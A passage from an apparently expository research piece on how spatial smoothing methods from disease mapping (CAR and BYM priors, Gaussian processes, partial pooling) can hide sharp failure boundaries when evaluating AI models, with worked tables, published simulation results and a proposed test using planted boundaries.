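More runs per cell weaken the smoothing. For a cell with failure rate p and n runs, the noise variance of the raw failure rate is p(1−p)/n. The prior's variance stays the same, so ten times as many runs give the data ten times the weight relative to the prior. The table shows the two examples with the same raw rates but different weights on the data.

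| Weight of the data relative to the smoothing | Jump in the six-cell row (raw: 0.90) | Failing cell in the five-cell row (raw: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

Doubling the data is enough to bring the isolated failure back above the threshold of 0.5. Doubling σ² would have the same effect but would also let through more noise.

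The same principle gives an exact formula in a simpler model that smooths each area towards the overall average instead of its neighbours. As Retegui and colleagues explain, the estimated risk is then

(1 − w) × average risk + w × raw ratio, with w = E / (E + μ/s²)

where E is the expected number of cases, μ the average risk and s² the variance of risk between areas. If μ is 1 and s² is 0.1, an area with 4 expected cases has a w of 0.29, and an area with 400 has a w of 0.98. With a raw ratio of 3 in both, the estimates would be 1.57 and 2.95.

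Quick, Song and Tabb (2020), in *Evaluating the Informativeness of the Besag-York-Mollié CAR Model*, used a similar comparison to estimate how much data a BYM prior is equivalent to. They fitted the model to deaths from heart disease in 1980 among people aged 35 to 54. In Oklahoma, where 64 of the 77 counties had fewer than 10 such deaths, the prior influenced the estimate for a county with three neighbours about as much as 23 additional deaths would. By this measure, a county with 8 expected deaths would get only about a quarter of its estimate from its own data. The prior's influence ranged from the equivalent of under 5.5 deaths in Virginia to over 36 in Ohio, and they found no clear pattern for predicting it. When they limited the prior to the equivalent of fewer than 6 deaths, Oklahoma's high-rate counties stood out more from their neighbours.

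Smoothing also lowers the rate less inside larger failure regions. In a long row of cells with both weights at 1, if the raw rate is 1 inside a region and 0 outside it, the highest smoothed rate is 0.45 for a region one cell wide, 0.79 for three cells and 0.92 for five. But even if the region is hundreds of cells wide, the smoothed rate rises by only 0.45 between the last cell outside it and the first cell inside. An evaluator would find the region and get its failure rate about right, but would not see how sharply the rate changes at its edge.

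Smoothing also lowers an isolated failure more when each cell has more neighbours. In a large square grid, where each cell has four neighbours, an isolated failing cell's rate falls from 1 to 0.25. With 20 neighbours, as in the graph that Broadwater and Broadwater built, and equal weights on all links, a cell's own result is one of 21 numbers in the average, so its smoothed rate would be about 0.05 if its neighbours stayed at 0. A densely linked graph, which an evaluator might choose to keep the graph connected, can therefore hide a single prompt that always fails.

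### The same effect in a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process has no list of neighbours, but its estimates flatten jumps for the same reason. Measured as departures from the expected rate, its estimates at the tested inputs are

m = K(K + s²I)⁻¹y

where y holds the raw results, K the covariances that the kernel assigns to each pair of inputs, and s² the noise variance, while I is the identity matrix. If K is the CAR covariance σ²(D − ρW)⁻¹, this is also the formula for the CAR estimates.

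We can write the results as a sum of patterns, some changing slowly across the inputs and some quickly. The usual kernels assign large variances to slow patterns and small ones to fast patterns, so the formula keeps most of the slow patterns and removes most of the fast ones as noise. Slow patterns alone can't produce a sharp change, so the estimate shows a gradual slope instead.

The error bars don't show that a cliff has been smoothed over. With a fixed kernel and noise level, their width depends on where the tested inputs are, not on the results, so a cliff doesn't widen them. If the evaluator estimates the kernel from the data, a cliff may shorten the estimated distance over which results are correlated, but this weakens the smoothing everywhere, including where it was useful.

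### Tests on maps with known risks

Nobody knows the true risks on a real disease map, so statisticians test these models on simulated ones. The most detailed early test is by Richardson, Thomson and colleagues (2004), in *Interpreting Posterior Relative Risk Estimates in Disease-Mapping Studies*. They used the 532 electoral wards of Yorkshire, with expected counts based on prostate cancer in men aged 45 to 64. They set the true relative risk to about 1 in most wards and raised it in five isolated wards, in one cluster of four wards, or in 20 clusters of different sizes. For the first two patterns, the raised risk was 1.5, 2 or 3. They also multiplied all the expected counts by 1, 2, 4 or 10. They simulated each of the resulting 36 scenarios 100 times.

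The table gives the average risk that the BYM model estimated for one of the isolated wards and for the four-ward cluster. The two had almost the same expected count per ward.

| Expected cases per ward | True risk 2, isolated ward | True risk 2, cluster | True risk 3, isolated ward | True risk 3, cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| About 11 | 1.07 | 1.14 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
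| About 22 | 1.12 | 1.23 | 1.86 | 2.11 |
| About 54 | 1.33 | 1.45 | 2.35 | 2.43 |

As in the calculations above, more data and a larger region both reduce the loss, but it is severe even with a fair amount of data. A ward with 54 expected cases and twice the normal risk would have about 108 cases, yet the model estimated its risk at only 1.33 times normal.

The model preserved raised risks better when the map had more of them. In the scenario with 20 clusters and the smallest counts, it estimated a true risk of 1.65 at 1.23 on average, whereas with a single cluster it estimated a true risk of 2 at only 1.08. The clusters differed in size, so the comparison isn't exact, but the global variance probably explains much of the difference. If nearly every area on the map is alike, the model estimates a small variance and smooths strongly. This is a problem for an evaluator looking for one rare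 failure region in a model that otherwise works well, because the smoothing would be strongest there.

The estimates understate raised risks, but the fitted model may still detect them. Richardson and colleagues also flagged a ward if the model gave at least an 80% probability that its risk was above 1. With about 22 expected cases per ward, this rule flagged the wards in the cluster with doubled risk 97% of the time, even though their average estimate was 1.23. It wrongly flagged no more than 10% of the normal wards in any scenario. But it detected a risk of 1.5 in an isolated ward with 22 expected cases only 22% of the time. A map of these probabilities is therefore better than a map of the estimates for finding raised risks, but it doesn't show how large the jumps are.

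Richardson and colleagues tried two alternatives. One was a version of BYM that penalises absolute differences instead of squared ones, so that a sudden jump is penalised no more than a gradual change of the same size. This made little difference overall. The other sorted wards into a variable number of risk classes. In the isolated ward with 11 expected cases, it estimated a tripled risk at 2.44, compared with 1.55 from BYM. However, it almost never detected isolated wards with a risk of 1.5.

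Later tests generally agree. *How does Poisson kriging compare to the popular BYM model* (2008) found that BYM gave smoother estimates and flagged fewer areas than kriging, which predicts each area's rate from a weighted average of nearby rates. Lee and Mitchell simulated 1,000 maps of Glasgow's 271 areas. In half of them, risk jumped at 74 borders, about a tenth of the total, and the other half had no jumps. BYM and Leroux estimates both had a typical error of 14.7% on the maps with jumps and about 8.7% on those without. A version that could remove the links between unlike neighbours had an error of 9.6% on the maps with jumps.

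*Discrete versus continuous domain models for disease mapping* (Konstantinoudis, Schuhmacher and colleagues, 2018) compared BYM with a model that applies a Gaussian process to the exact addresses of cases. It simulated childhood leukaemia in the canton of Zürich in 39 scenarios, with 300 data sets for each. In most scenarios, risk was higher around three centres, either inside sharp-edged circles or on smooth hills with the same number of excess cases. Neither model properly captured the risk in circles with a radius of 1 km.

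For the largest circles, with a radius of 10 km and five times the normal risk, the Gaussian process did well except near the edges. More data helps, but it takes a lot to overcome a prior that assumes there are no edges. Ten times as many cases reduced the Gaussian process's typical error by 40% when the risk formed smooth hills, but by only 22% when it had sharp edges. With the larger number of cases, its 95% intervals contained the true risk on 99% of the map for the hills and 84% for the circles.

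### Why statisticians still smooth

Mapping the raw rates instead is often much worse. *A hierarchical Bayesian approach to multiple testing in disease mapping* notes that when the true risk is 1, the variance of an area's raw ratio is one divided by its expected count. In one simulation by Richardson and colleagues, the raw ratios of normal wards ranged from 0 to 11, while nearly all the smoothed estimates were between 0.9 and 1.1.

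Real maps have the same problem. *Spatial Epidemiology* describes a map of adult leukaemia in the West Midlands of England, where the raw ratios varied more than threefold. Many of the extremes were in rural wards far from Birmingham. Smoothing removed all the extremes. Most were probably noise, but we can't tell from the map alone whether a few were real.

Noise tends to produce even more false boundaries than false high rates, because a map has more links than cells. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 prompts five times each, and every prompt has a true failure rate of 5%. About 23 prompts will fail at least twice, giving them a raw rate of 40% or more. If the graph has 10,000 links, about 350 of them will join prompts whose raw rates differ by at least 40 percentage points, even though their true rates are identical.

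Smoothing can even make a true boundary easier to detect. In a long row of cells with both weights at 1, it reduces the random error in the difference between two neighbours by 70%. The jump at the edge of a wide failure region shrinks by only 55%, so it stands out more clearly from the noise. The jump beside an isolated failing cell shrinks by 72%, which makes it slightly harder to detect. An evaluator who looks for boundaries on a smoothed map therefore needs a lower threshold than on a raw one, and should expect to miss the smallest regions.

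There is no simple way to choose the right amount of smoothing. Retegui, Ugarte and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Smoothing for Multivariate Disease Mapping Models*, warn against choosing it by how well the model fits the observed counts, since the raw rates always fit perfectly. A low average error can also mislead. In the Zürich simulations with 1 km circles, five times the normal risk and the most cases, BYM missed the raised risk inside the circles but still had a lower overall error than the Gaussian process (9.8 against 14.0 on the study's scale). The circles covered so little of the map that BYM's better estimates elsewhere outweighed its errors inside them.

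## What smoothing-based evaluations of AI models hide and what they reveal

Most evaluations smooth their results in some way, although evaluators don't use CAR priors yet. A benchmark average gives a single failure rate for all prompts. Partial pooling pulls the rates of small groups towards a shared average. Some evaluations average over many rewordings of the same question. Others fit a surrogate, a statistical model that takes little compute and predicts from a prompt's embedding whether the AI model will fail. All of these methods can hide a boundary, but some also help to find failures that the raw results miss.

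### Benchmark averages

Suppose that a model fails 90% of the time on 2% of inputs and 2% of the time on the rest. Its average failure rate is

0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0376

or 3.76%. A model that fails 3.76% of the time on every input has the same average. A bigger benchmark doesn't help to distinguish them. If the evaluator draws inputs at random and runs each once, every run has a 3.76% chance of failure with either model, so the total number of failures follows exactly the same distribution. Running each prompt twice does separate them:

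| | Failures concentrated in 2% of inputs | Failures spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 3.76% | 3.76% |
| Expected failures in one run of 1,000 prompts | 37.6 | 37.6 |
| Expected prompts that fail both of two runs | 16.6 | 1.4 |

But the number of double failures doesn't show where the bad inputs are. They could form one failure region with a sharp edge or be 20 isolated prompts in different parts of the map. To find out, the evaluator has to check which failed prompts are neighbours. An average can also hide a change over time. If an update turned the concentrated pattern into the even one, a failure region would disappear but the benchmark score would stay the same.

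In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) measured how evenly models perform across the subdomains of 19 benchmarks, and found that this evenness varied widely between benchmarks. When they removed questions from overrepresented subdomains, average accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, often shifted significantly, while accuracy on BoolQ, a reading test with yes-or-no answers, changed much less. A benchmark average therefore depends partly on how many questions its creators included on each subject.

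### Partial pooling

The obvious alternative is to report a separate rate for each group of prompts, but the rates of small groups are noisy. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a standard remedy. It divides each domain i into subdomains j, and models the number of correct responses C_ij out of N_ij as

C_ij ~ Binomial(N_ij, θ_ij)

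θ_ij ~ Beta(μ_i ν_i, (1 − μ_i) ν_i)

Here θ_ij is the model's success probability in the subdomain, μ_i is the expected success probability in the whole domain, and ν_i sets how close the subdomains should be to it. If we know μ_i and ν_i, the estimate for a subdomain is

(μ_i ν_i + C_ij) / (ν_i + N_ij)

The prior has the same effect as ν_i extra runs with the domain's average success rate. Suppose that the average success rate is 96%, ν_i is 20, and the model fails every time in one subdomain:

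| Runs in the subdomain | Raw failure rate | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 9% |
| 5 | 100% | 23% |
| 20 | 100% | 52% |
| 100 | 100% | 84% |

Partial pooling differs from a CAR prior because it moves estimates towards the domain's average rather than towards neighbouring estimates. In the six-cell row from the previous section, where three cells had a raw failure rate of 5% and three had 95%, partial pooling with equal weight on the data and the 50% average would give 27.5% for the first three cells and 72.5% for the others. The jump shrinks by half but still happens in one step, whereas the CAR prior turned it into a slope. However, partial pooling doesn't make a failure region more credible when it covers several adjacent groups. Like the method of Llewellyn and colleagues, it also can't show a boundary inside a group.

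The data for each group can be very sparse. *DEPART* (2026) splits the variation in accuracy across languages into parts due to the language itself, its interaction with the model and its interaction with the benchmark. Many combinations of language and benchmark have only one trial, and a single number sets how much all these combinations can vary. As with the single variance in a CAR prior, one very poor result among many unremarkable ones is therefore heavily smoothed.

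Partial pooling is still useful for comparing AI models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2025) provides a general framework for it. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that methods that ignore how the data are grouped give biased estimates and can produce spurious differences between models. On a benchmark for AI agents, hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to changes in the data than estimates from resampling whole groups. The paper also notes that evaluators rarely use hierarchical models, so a failure region is currently more likely to be hidden by a plain average than by a hierarchical estimate.

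### Averages over rewordings

Averaging over different wordings of a question gives a better idea of how a model handles the question itself. But suppose one model answers half of all questions correctly under every wording and the other half under none, while another answers every question correctly under half of its wordings. Both average 50%. If a user tries five random wordings of a random question, the first model has a 50% chance of getting at least one right and the same chance of getting all five right. For the second model, the chances are 97% and 3%.

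In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found milder versions of this contrast in real models. They used GPT-4.1-mini to reword questions from six benchmarks and kept only the versions that other language models judged equivalent to the original. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had average success rates within 0.1 points of each other. Given five wordings of a question, Llama 3 8B was 10.0 points more likely to get all of them right and 9.3 points less likely to get at least one right. Among 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages, these two measures ranked the models in opposite orders about half the time.

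The typical model answered 37% of MMLU questions correctly under some wordings but not others. The share was 55% on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and 6% on SimpleQA, where the models failed most questions under every wording.

If a model passes a question in some wordings and fails it in others, any series of small edits that turns a passing wording into a failing one must cross a boundary where the result flips. An average over wordings that is neither 0% nor 100% shows that such a flip exists, but not which edit causes it. In the main experiments, the models always chose the most likely next token, so their answers hardly varied between runs. When a model samples its answers at random instead, the failure rate may change much less at the boundary.

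Rerunning the same wording can't replace testing other wordings. In an experiment with random sampling, Qwen-3 8B's answers to the same TruthfulQA question differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% of the time when it changed. Different wordings produced more disagreement than repeated runs in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark that Faghih and colleagues tested.

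### How ProEval fits a surface

ProEval, which Huang and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, is the most detailed recent example of a surrogate for evaluating language models. It treats the model's score on prompt x as an unknown function f(x), which is 1 if the model fails and 0 if it succeeds. The evaluator wants to know the average of f over a benchmark and the superlevel set, the set of prompts where f is at least some threshold λ.

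**Choosing the prior.** ProEval starts from a Gaussian process with a mean μ(x) and a kernel k(x, x′), and has three ways of describing a prompt. It can use the raw embedding, an embedding that a small neural network has tuned on earlier results, or the scores of other models on the same prompt. With embeddings, it uses a Matérn kernel. One common version is

k(d) = (1 + √3 d/ℓ) e^(−√3 d/ℓ)

where d is the distance between the embeddings and ℓ sets how far the correlation extends. Other versions allow rougher surfaces, but all of them describe continuous functions. A Matérn surface can be steep, but it can't jump.

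**Updating on results.** After t tests, the estimate for any prompt is

μ_t(x) = μ(x) + k(x, X)(K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − μ(X))

This extends the Gaussian process formula from the previous section to untested prompts. X holds the tested prompts, and σ² is the noise variance (s² in that formula).

ProEval then estimates the average by taking the mean of μ_t(x) over the whole benchmark, a technique called Bayesian quadrature. It chooses each new prompt to minimize the uncertainty in this estimate. With a fixed kernel, that choice doesn't depend on the results so far, so the evaluator can pick all the prompts in advance. But an unexpected failure then doesn't lead to more tests near it.

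An evaluation can get the average right even when its estimates for individual prompts are wrong. In the earlier example about refusals, the estimated refusal rates for killing a Python process, stopping one and killing weeds were 40%, 36% and 14%, an average of 30%. If the model actually refuses 40% of prompts with the word "kill" and 10% of others, the true rates are 40%, 10% and 40%, which also average 30%. The second estimate is 26 points too high and the third is 26 points too low, so the errors cancel out.

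**Searching for failures.** To find members of the superlevel set, ProEval considers the prompts for which

μ_t(x) + β σ_t(x) ≥ λ

where σ_t(x) is the uncertainty about prompt x and β sets how much weight it gets. From these, it picks the prompt with the greatest uncertainty. Prompts that seem safe and are similar to ones already tested don't qualify, so the search can overlook a small failure region surrounded by successes.

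Using other models' scores avoids the assumption that similar texts have similar results, but the estimates could entirely miss a failure region unique to the tested model. The covariance between two prompts comes from how the other models' results on them vary together. If all those models answered a question correctly, its prior mean is 0 and its covariance with every prompt, including itself, is also 0. The formula above will then leave its estimated failure rate at 0 even if the evaluator tests the question and the model fails.

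*AutoODD* (2025) also fits a Gaussian process over prompt embeddings to guide a search for failures. The search performed best on a case with a missing colour, which the paper attributes to digit embeddings being closer together than colour embeddings. In small input spaces, it did about as well as random search. When such a search finds few failures, an evaluator can't easily tell whether the model has few or the embedding is unsuitable.

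### Accurate averages and unknown edges

Huang and colleagues compared ProEval with random sampling when only 1% of a benchmark, or 7 to 20 prompts, can be tested. The table shows the error in the estimated failure rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash, in percentage points. The benchmarks cover mathematics, law, reasoning, images and safety judgements.

| Benchmark | Random sampling | ProEval with raw embeddings | ProEval with other models' scores |
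|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 10.0 | 17.8 | 6.7 |
| DIVE | 10.8 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| GQA | 5.2 | 17.7 | 1.6 |
| GSM8K | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Jigsaw | 5.3 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| MMLU (law) | 6.3 | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| StrategyQA | 6.2 | 12.8 | 1.1 |
| SVAMP | 6.5 | 8.3 | 0.5 |
| ToxicChat | 6.4 | 12.5 | 0.2 |

ProEval beat random sampling on all nine benchmarks when it used other models' scores, but on only two when it used raw embeddings. The paper's strong headline results thus depend heavily on other models having similar weaknesses.

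The poor result for raw embeddings may be specific to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The same method beat random sampling on eight of nine benchmarks for GPT-4o and seven of nine for GPT-5. The result also depends on the prior mean, which in this setting came from other models' scores. When ProEval had no earlier results for the benchmark and started from a mean of 0.5 everywhere, raw embeddings beat random sampling on six of the nine benchmarks for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each ProEval figure comes from a single fixed choice of prompts, so luck probably explains some of these differences.

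A method can have a low error even if its map shows no failures. One variant of ProEval rounds its estimates for individual prompts to 0 or 1 before adding them up. On SVAMP, a set of simple math problems, its error was exactly 4.1 points with both raw and tuned embeddings, and a competing method had the same error in all five of its runs. This is probably because the true failure rate was 4.1% and all of them estimated that the model never fails. That estimate would still count as better than random sampling, which had an error of 6.5 points.

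Raw embeddings were much more useful for finding failures. On StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, 48.0% of the prompts that ProEval selected made Gemini 2.5 Flash fail, compared with 17.3% of randomly chosen ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the figures were 30.0% and 7.0%. The search needed three or four tests on average to find its first failure, while random selection needed about nine on StrategyQA and twelve on GSM8K. Similar prompts evidently tend to fail together, at least on these two benchmarks. ProEval's results were less varied, though, scoring about 0.7 on both benchmarks on a measure of how spread out they are in the embedding, compared with 1 for random selection.

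ProEval can also generate new prompts that resemble likely failures. In mathematics, the tested model failed on 27.7% of these prompts, compared with 7.3% of those generated without guidance. Some of these failures may be due to faulty questions. One example asks about a boy dividing 85 jelly beans equally between two bowls, which is impossible without cutting one in half. Huang and colleagues checked 80 generated questions by hand and found that the model that wrote them had answered 90% correctly.

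These experiments measured the error in the estimated average, the number and variety of failures, and the time to the first failure, but none tested whether ProEval can locate a boundary. A search could do well on all four measures by finding many failures in the middle of a region, without establishing how far the region extends or whether the failure rate drops abruptly at its edge.

*ProbeLLM*, by a different group, comes closer. Huang and colleagues collect pairs of failures and nearby successes, which put limits on where the failures stop. But the two prompts in a pair may still be far apart, and a single pass and a single failure don't establish the failure rate on either side. Huang and colleagues note in a footnote that they use "boundary" only in an empirical, diagnostic sense.

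### Failures that few runs miss and failures that smoothing hides

Too few runs can hide a failure even without smoothing. Broadwater and Broadwater compared five runs per prompt with 150, and the effect was even larger for Gemma 3n E4B than for Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma's unsafe-response rate was 0.63% in both tests, but the number of prompts seen to fail rose from 84 to 290. The extra failures were absent from the shorter test's raw results, so only more runs, not a different prior, could have revealed them for certain.

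Smoothing can still help decide which prompts to run again. Broadwater and Broadwater compared their neighbour-based ranking with several others by lift, which is the number of hidden failures in a ranking's top tenth divided by the number expected from a random tenth.

| Ranking method | Lift for Qwen | Lift for Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the five closest prompts that failed | 2.40 | 1.68 |
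| Share of the 20 nearest prompts that failed | 2.31 | 1.82 |
| Prompt length, longest first | 0.82 | 1.64 |
| Model trained on embeddings and text features | 2.54 | 1.87 |

For each prompt, the analysis excluded neighbours with the same intent, so the result can't come only from rewordings of one request and must reflect similar failure rates across at least some different requests. For Gemma, however, choosing the longest prompts worked almost as well as choosing those most similar to known failures, so embedding similarity may partly be a proxy for prompt length. Even for Qwen, the tenth of prompts most similar to known failures contained only 190 of the 790 hidden failures.

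Some of the hidden failures may be errors by the automated judge that labelled the responses. It agreed with a human on 80% of a sample of 200. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe response in a thousand, about 14% of perfectly safe prompts would appear to fail at least once in 150 runs. The rate of wrong flags must have been lower than that on Gemma's responses, since only 3.8% of the prompts that had passed five runs later failed. If the rate was the same for both models, these errors could account for up to about a quarter of Qwen's hidden failures.

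Smoothing also hides failures, but only in the estimate, and they still appear in the raw results. Suppose a smoothing model gives the average failure rate of a prompt's neighbours the same weight as 20 extra runs. Prompt A has a true failure rate of 10%, like its neighbours. Prompt B has a true failure rate of 90%, but its neighbours average 2%.

| | Result of 5 runs | Smoothed estimate | Result of 50 runs | Smoothed estimate |
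|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0 failures | 8% | 5 failures | 10% |
| Prompt B | 5 failures | 22% | 45 failures | 65% |

With five runs, the smoothed estimate for A is nearly right and the raw rate of 0% is wrong. For B, the raw rate of 100% is much closer to the truth than the smoothed 22%. More runs improve both estimates, but the five existing results for B are enough to find the problem. An evaluator only needs to publish the raw counts next to the smoothed rates and look at the prompts where they differ most.

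That check is impossible for prompts with no results. If the evaluator never tests prompt B, the estimated failure rate for B will be about 2%, and nothing in the data will contradict it. When ProEval tests 1% of a benchmark, there are no results to check its estimates against for the other 99%.

### A test with a planted boundary

We would need to know where the boundaries are on a real prompt map to measure how much smoothing hides. We propose the following test, which adapts statisticians' disease-map simulations to prompts.

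The evaluator would take several thousand existing prompts, embed them and build the adjacency matrix as usual. A short program would then decide the results by a known rule, such as the earlier example's jump from 2% to 90% when numbers have more than ten digits. The prompts and their embeddings would be real, but the failure rate of each prompt would be known exactly. The test would go as follows:

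1. Plant several boundaries, one at a time. Some should follow a feature that the embedding captures well, such as topic, and others a feature that it captures poorly, such as the number of digits.
2. Create two control maps with the same average failure rate as each planted map. On one, the rate rises gradually across the map, and on the other it is the same everywhere.
3. Generate results with 1, 5 and 20 runs per prompt.
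4. Set aside pairs of neighbouring prompts near the boundary. Half of the pairs should have one prompt on each side, and the other half should be equally far apart but on the same side.
5. Fit a smooth model and a boundary-aware model to the remaining results, with the same adjacency matrix.
6. Compare the difference in failure rate that each model predicts within each pair with the true difference, and count the boundaries that each model reports on the control maps.

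The pairs matter because the problem would barely change an overall score. If 2% of the links on the map cross the boundary, and the smooth model underestimates the 88-point jump by 50 points on each, its average error over all links would rise by only 1 point.

Withholding every result for a pair may put some boundary-aware models at a disadvantage, because they use the difference between the results at a link's two ends to determine whether to weaken it. The evaluator should therefore repeat the test with a few runs available for each prompt in the pair. The original test measures how well a model predicts results for untested prompts, and the second measures how well it preserves a jump already present in the data.

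If the boundary-aware model estimates the differences across the boundary more accurately, without reporting more false boundaries on the controls, then the smooth prior was obscuring differences that a better prior can recover. If the two models do equally well with 20 runs per prompt, the evaluator can use the simpler model with that many runs. Both models may also fail on the boundary that depends on the number of digits, in which case the problem is the embedding and neither prior can fix it.

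A planted rule is neater than anything a real model is likely to learn, so success here would not guarantee success elsewhere. A harder test would be to train a small model to fail on prompts that meet the rule. We would no longer know its exact failure rates, but 200 runs on a prompt where it fails 90% of the time would measure that rate to within about 4 points, precise enough to judge a jump of this size.

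## Priors that let neighbouring areas differ

The most direct way to stop a CAR prior from flattening a cliff is to remove the link that crosses it. In the earlier six-cell row, the cliff lies between the third and fourth cells, and removing their link splits the row into two groups. The cells within each group already have equal rates, so smoothing doesn't change them.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
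|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Smoothed, all links | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Smoothed, middle link removed | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The isolated failing cell has two links, and both have to go:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Smoothed, all links | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
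| Smoothed, one link of cell 3 removed | 0 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Smoothed, both links of cell 3 removed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The failing cell then has only its own data, which is a problem if it had only a few runs.

The hard part is choosing which links to remove. Each removal lets the estimates follow the data more closely, so a method based only on closeness of fit would remove every link and return the raw rates. Removals therefore need their own penalty. Suppose each one adds 0.30 to the sum of misfit and smoothing penalty that the smoothed rates minimise. In the six-cell row, this sum is 0.36 with all links and 0.30 without the middle one, so the middle link is removed. In the five-cell row, the sum is 0.55 with all links, 0.68 with one removed and 0.60 with both removed, so the links stay. A removal penalty low enough to reveal a cliff can therefore still hide an isolated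 failure, even one with a larger jump, because every link to the isolated cell has to be removed. A failing prompt with 20 neighbours would need 20 removals, each adding to the sum.

Wu and Banerjee sort the probabilistic methods into those that model the entries of the adjacency matrix and those that give neighbouring effects a positive probability of being exactly equal. Other methods keep the links between areas fixed and look for jumps afterwards, or divide the map into clusters before smoothing.

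### Smoothing first, then flagging large differences

Lu and Carlin keep every link. They fit an ordinary smooth model and then calculate, for each pair of neighbours i and j,

BLV_ij = |R_i − R_j|

where R_i is the estimated risk in area i. (BLV stands for "boundary likelihood value", although it is a difference in risk.) A border counts as a boundary if its value is above a cut-off, or if it is among the top few per cent on the map. The inputs are the case counts, the adjacency matrix and the cut-off, and the output is a list of flagged borders.

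The cut-off largely determines the result. In the six-cell row, the smoothed rates of neighbours differ by 0.05, 0.15, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05. The cliff is detected with a cut-off of 0.3 but missed with one of 0.5, even though the raw jump is 0.90. Flagging the top 20% of links always produces one boundary in a row of six cells, even if the row has none. Lee and Mitchell note that critics object to the analyst choosing the number of boundaries, which the analysis should determine. A Bayesian model can also give the probability that a difference exceeds the cut-off, and Lu and Carlin required a probability of 99%. This accounts for noise, but the analyst still has to decide how large a jump matters.

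Lee (2023), in *Identifying boundaries in spatially continuous risk surfaces*, took a similar approach to hospital admissions for respiratory disease in Glasgow. The model estimates risk on a grid of 2,923 squares, each 250 metres wide, and an edge-detection algorithm from computer vision then looks for steep changes. A boundary can therefore run through an administrative area, whereas most methods assume that each area has a single risk. Lee kept all the links between neighbouring squares for two reasons. First, there are 5,620 links, so estimates of their weights would probably depend heavily on the prior. Second, removing a link makes a steep change between its two squares more likely, which could bias the search towards boundaries that the model has already put in. Keeping the links causes the opposite bias, because it shrinks real jumps in risk.

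### Estimating the links

The alternative is to treat each link as an unknown. Lee (2019), in *Using prior information to identify boundaries in disease risk maps*, reviews an early model of this kind, which Lu and colleagues published in 2007:

w_ij ~ Bernoulli(p_ij)

ln(p_ij/(1 − p_ij)) = α₀ + α₁z_ij

Here w_ij is 1 if the link between areas i and j is present and 0 if it is absent, and z_ij measures how different the two areas are, for example in their smoking rates. If α₀ is 3 and α₁ is −2, two areas with no difference have a 95% chance of a link. The chance falls to 73% when z_ij is 1 and 5% when it is 3. The model estimates α₀, α₁ and the links together with the risks, and gives the probability that each link is absent.

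Rushworth, Lee and Sarran (2014), in *An adaptive spatio-temporal smoothing model for estimating trends and step changes*, let each weight take any value between 0 and 1 and need no measure of difference. Instead, they use several years of data and assume that the weights stay the same throughout. Their prior is

ln(w_ij/(1 − w_ij)) ~ N(15, ζ²)

with the left-hand side restricted to values between −15 and 15. This favours weights near 1, and when ζ is large it also allows weights near 0, with few in between. When they centred the prior on 0 instead, the model found spurious boundaries in initial simulations.

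They tested the model on simulated disease counts for 323 English local authorities, some with 1.5 times the normal risk. They scored it by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a randomly chosen true boundary gets a lower estimated weight than a randomly chosen ordinary border. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

| Expected cases per area per year | Years of data | Score |
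|---|---|---|
| 75 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 75 | 5 | over 0.99 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.67 |

With 75 cases and five years, the adaptive model's typical error in the estimated risks was about half that of a similar model with fixed links. With only 10 cases, it was less accurate than one of the two smooth models in the comparison.

Rushworth and colleagues tried a prior that makes boundaries more likely to join up into lines, as they often do on a map, and it did much worse. With five years of data and 75 cases, it scored about 0.5 in one set of simulations and 0.59 in another, apparently because it added false boundaries next to the real ones. This is a reason for evaluators to be wary of assuming that boundaries between prompts will form neat lines.

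In real data on hospital admissions from 2001 to 2010, the model found at least a 99% probability of a boundary at about 15% of borders for circulatory disease and 17% for respiratory disease. The two sets of boundaries agreed on 92% of borders. The estimated variance of the random effects was 57% lower for circulatory disease and 67% lower for respiratory disease than with fixed links. When the model can drop the links across a sharp change, it no longer needs a large variance to fit that change, so it can smooth away more noise everywhere else.

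### More links than cells

Glasgow has 271 areas and 701 links, or about 2.6 unknown links for every observed count. The graph that Broadwater and Broadwater built from safety prompts has between 10 and 20 links per prompt. With so many unknowns, very different sets of links can explain the same data about equally well, a problem statisticians call weak identification.

Lee demonstrates the problem with emergency hospital admissions in Glasgow in 2010. Each link started with a 50% probability of being present, which was meant to let the data determine the boundaries. After fitting, 95.3% of the links still had a probability between 25% and 75%. The model gave 41% of borders a probability above 50% of being boundaries, but only 3% a probability above 75%. It also fitted the data hardly better than the ordinary Leroux prior. Another prior with the same aim estimated the overall share of links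 from the data, but it found almost no boundaries on simulated maps that had 74 of them.

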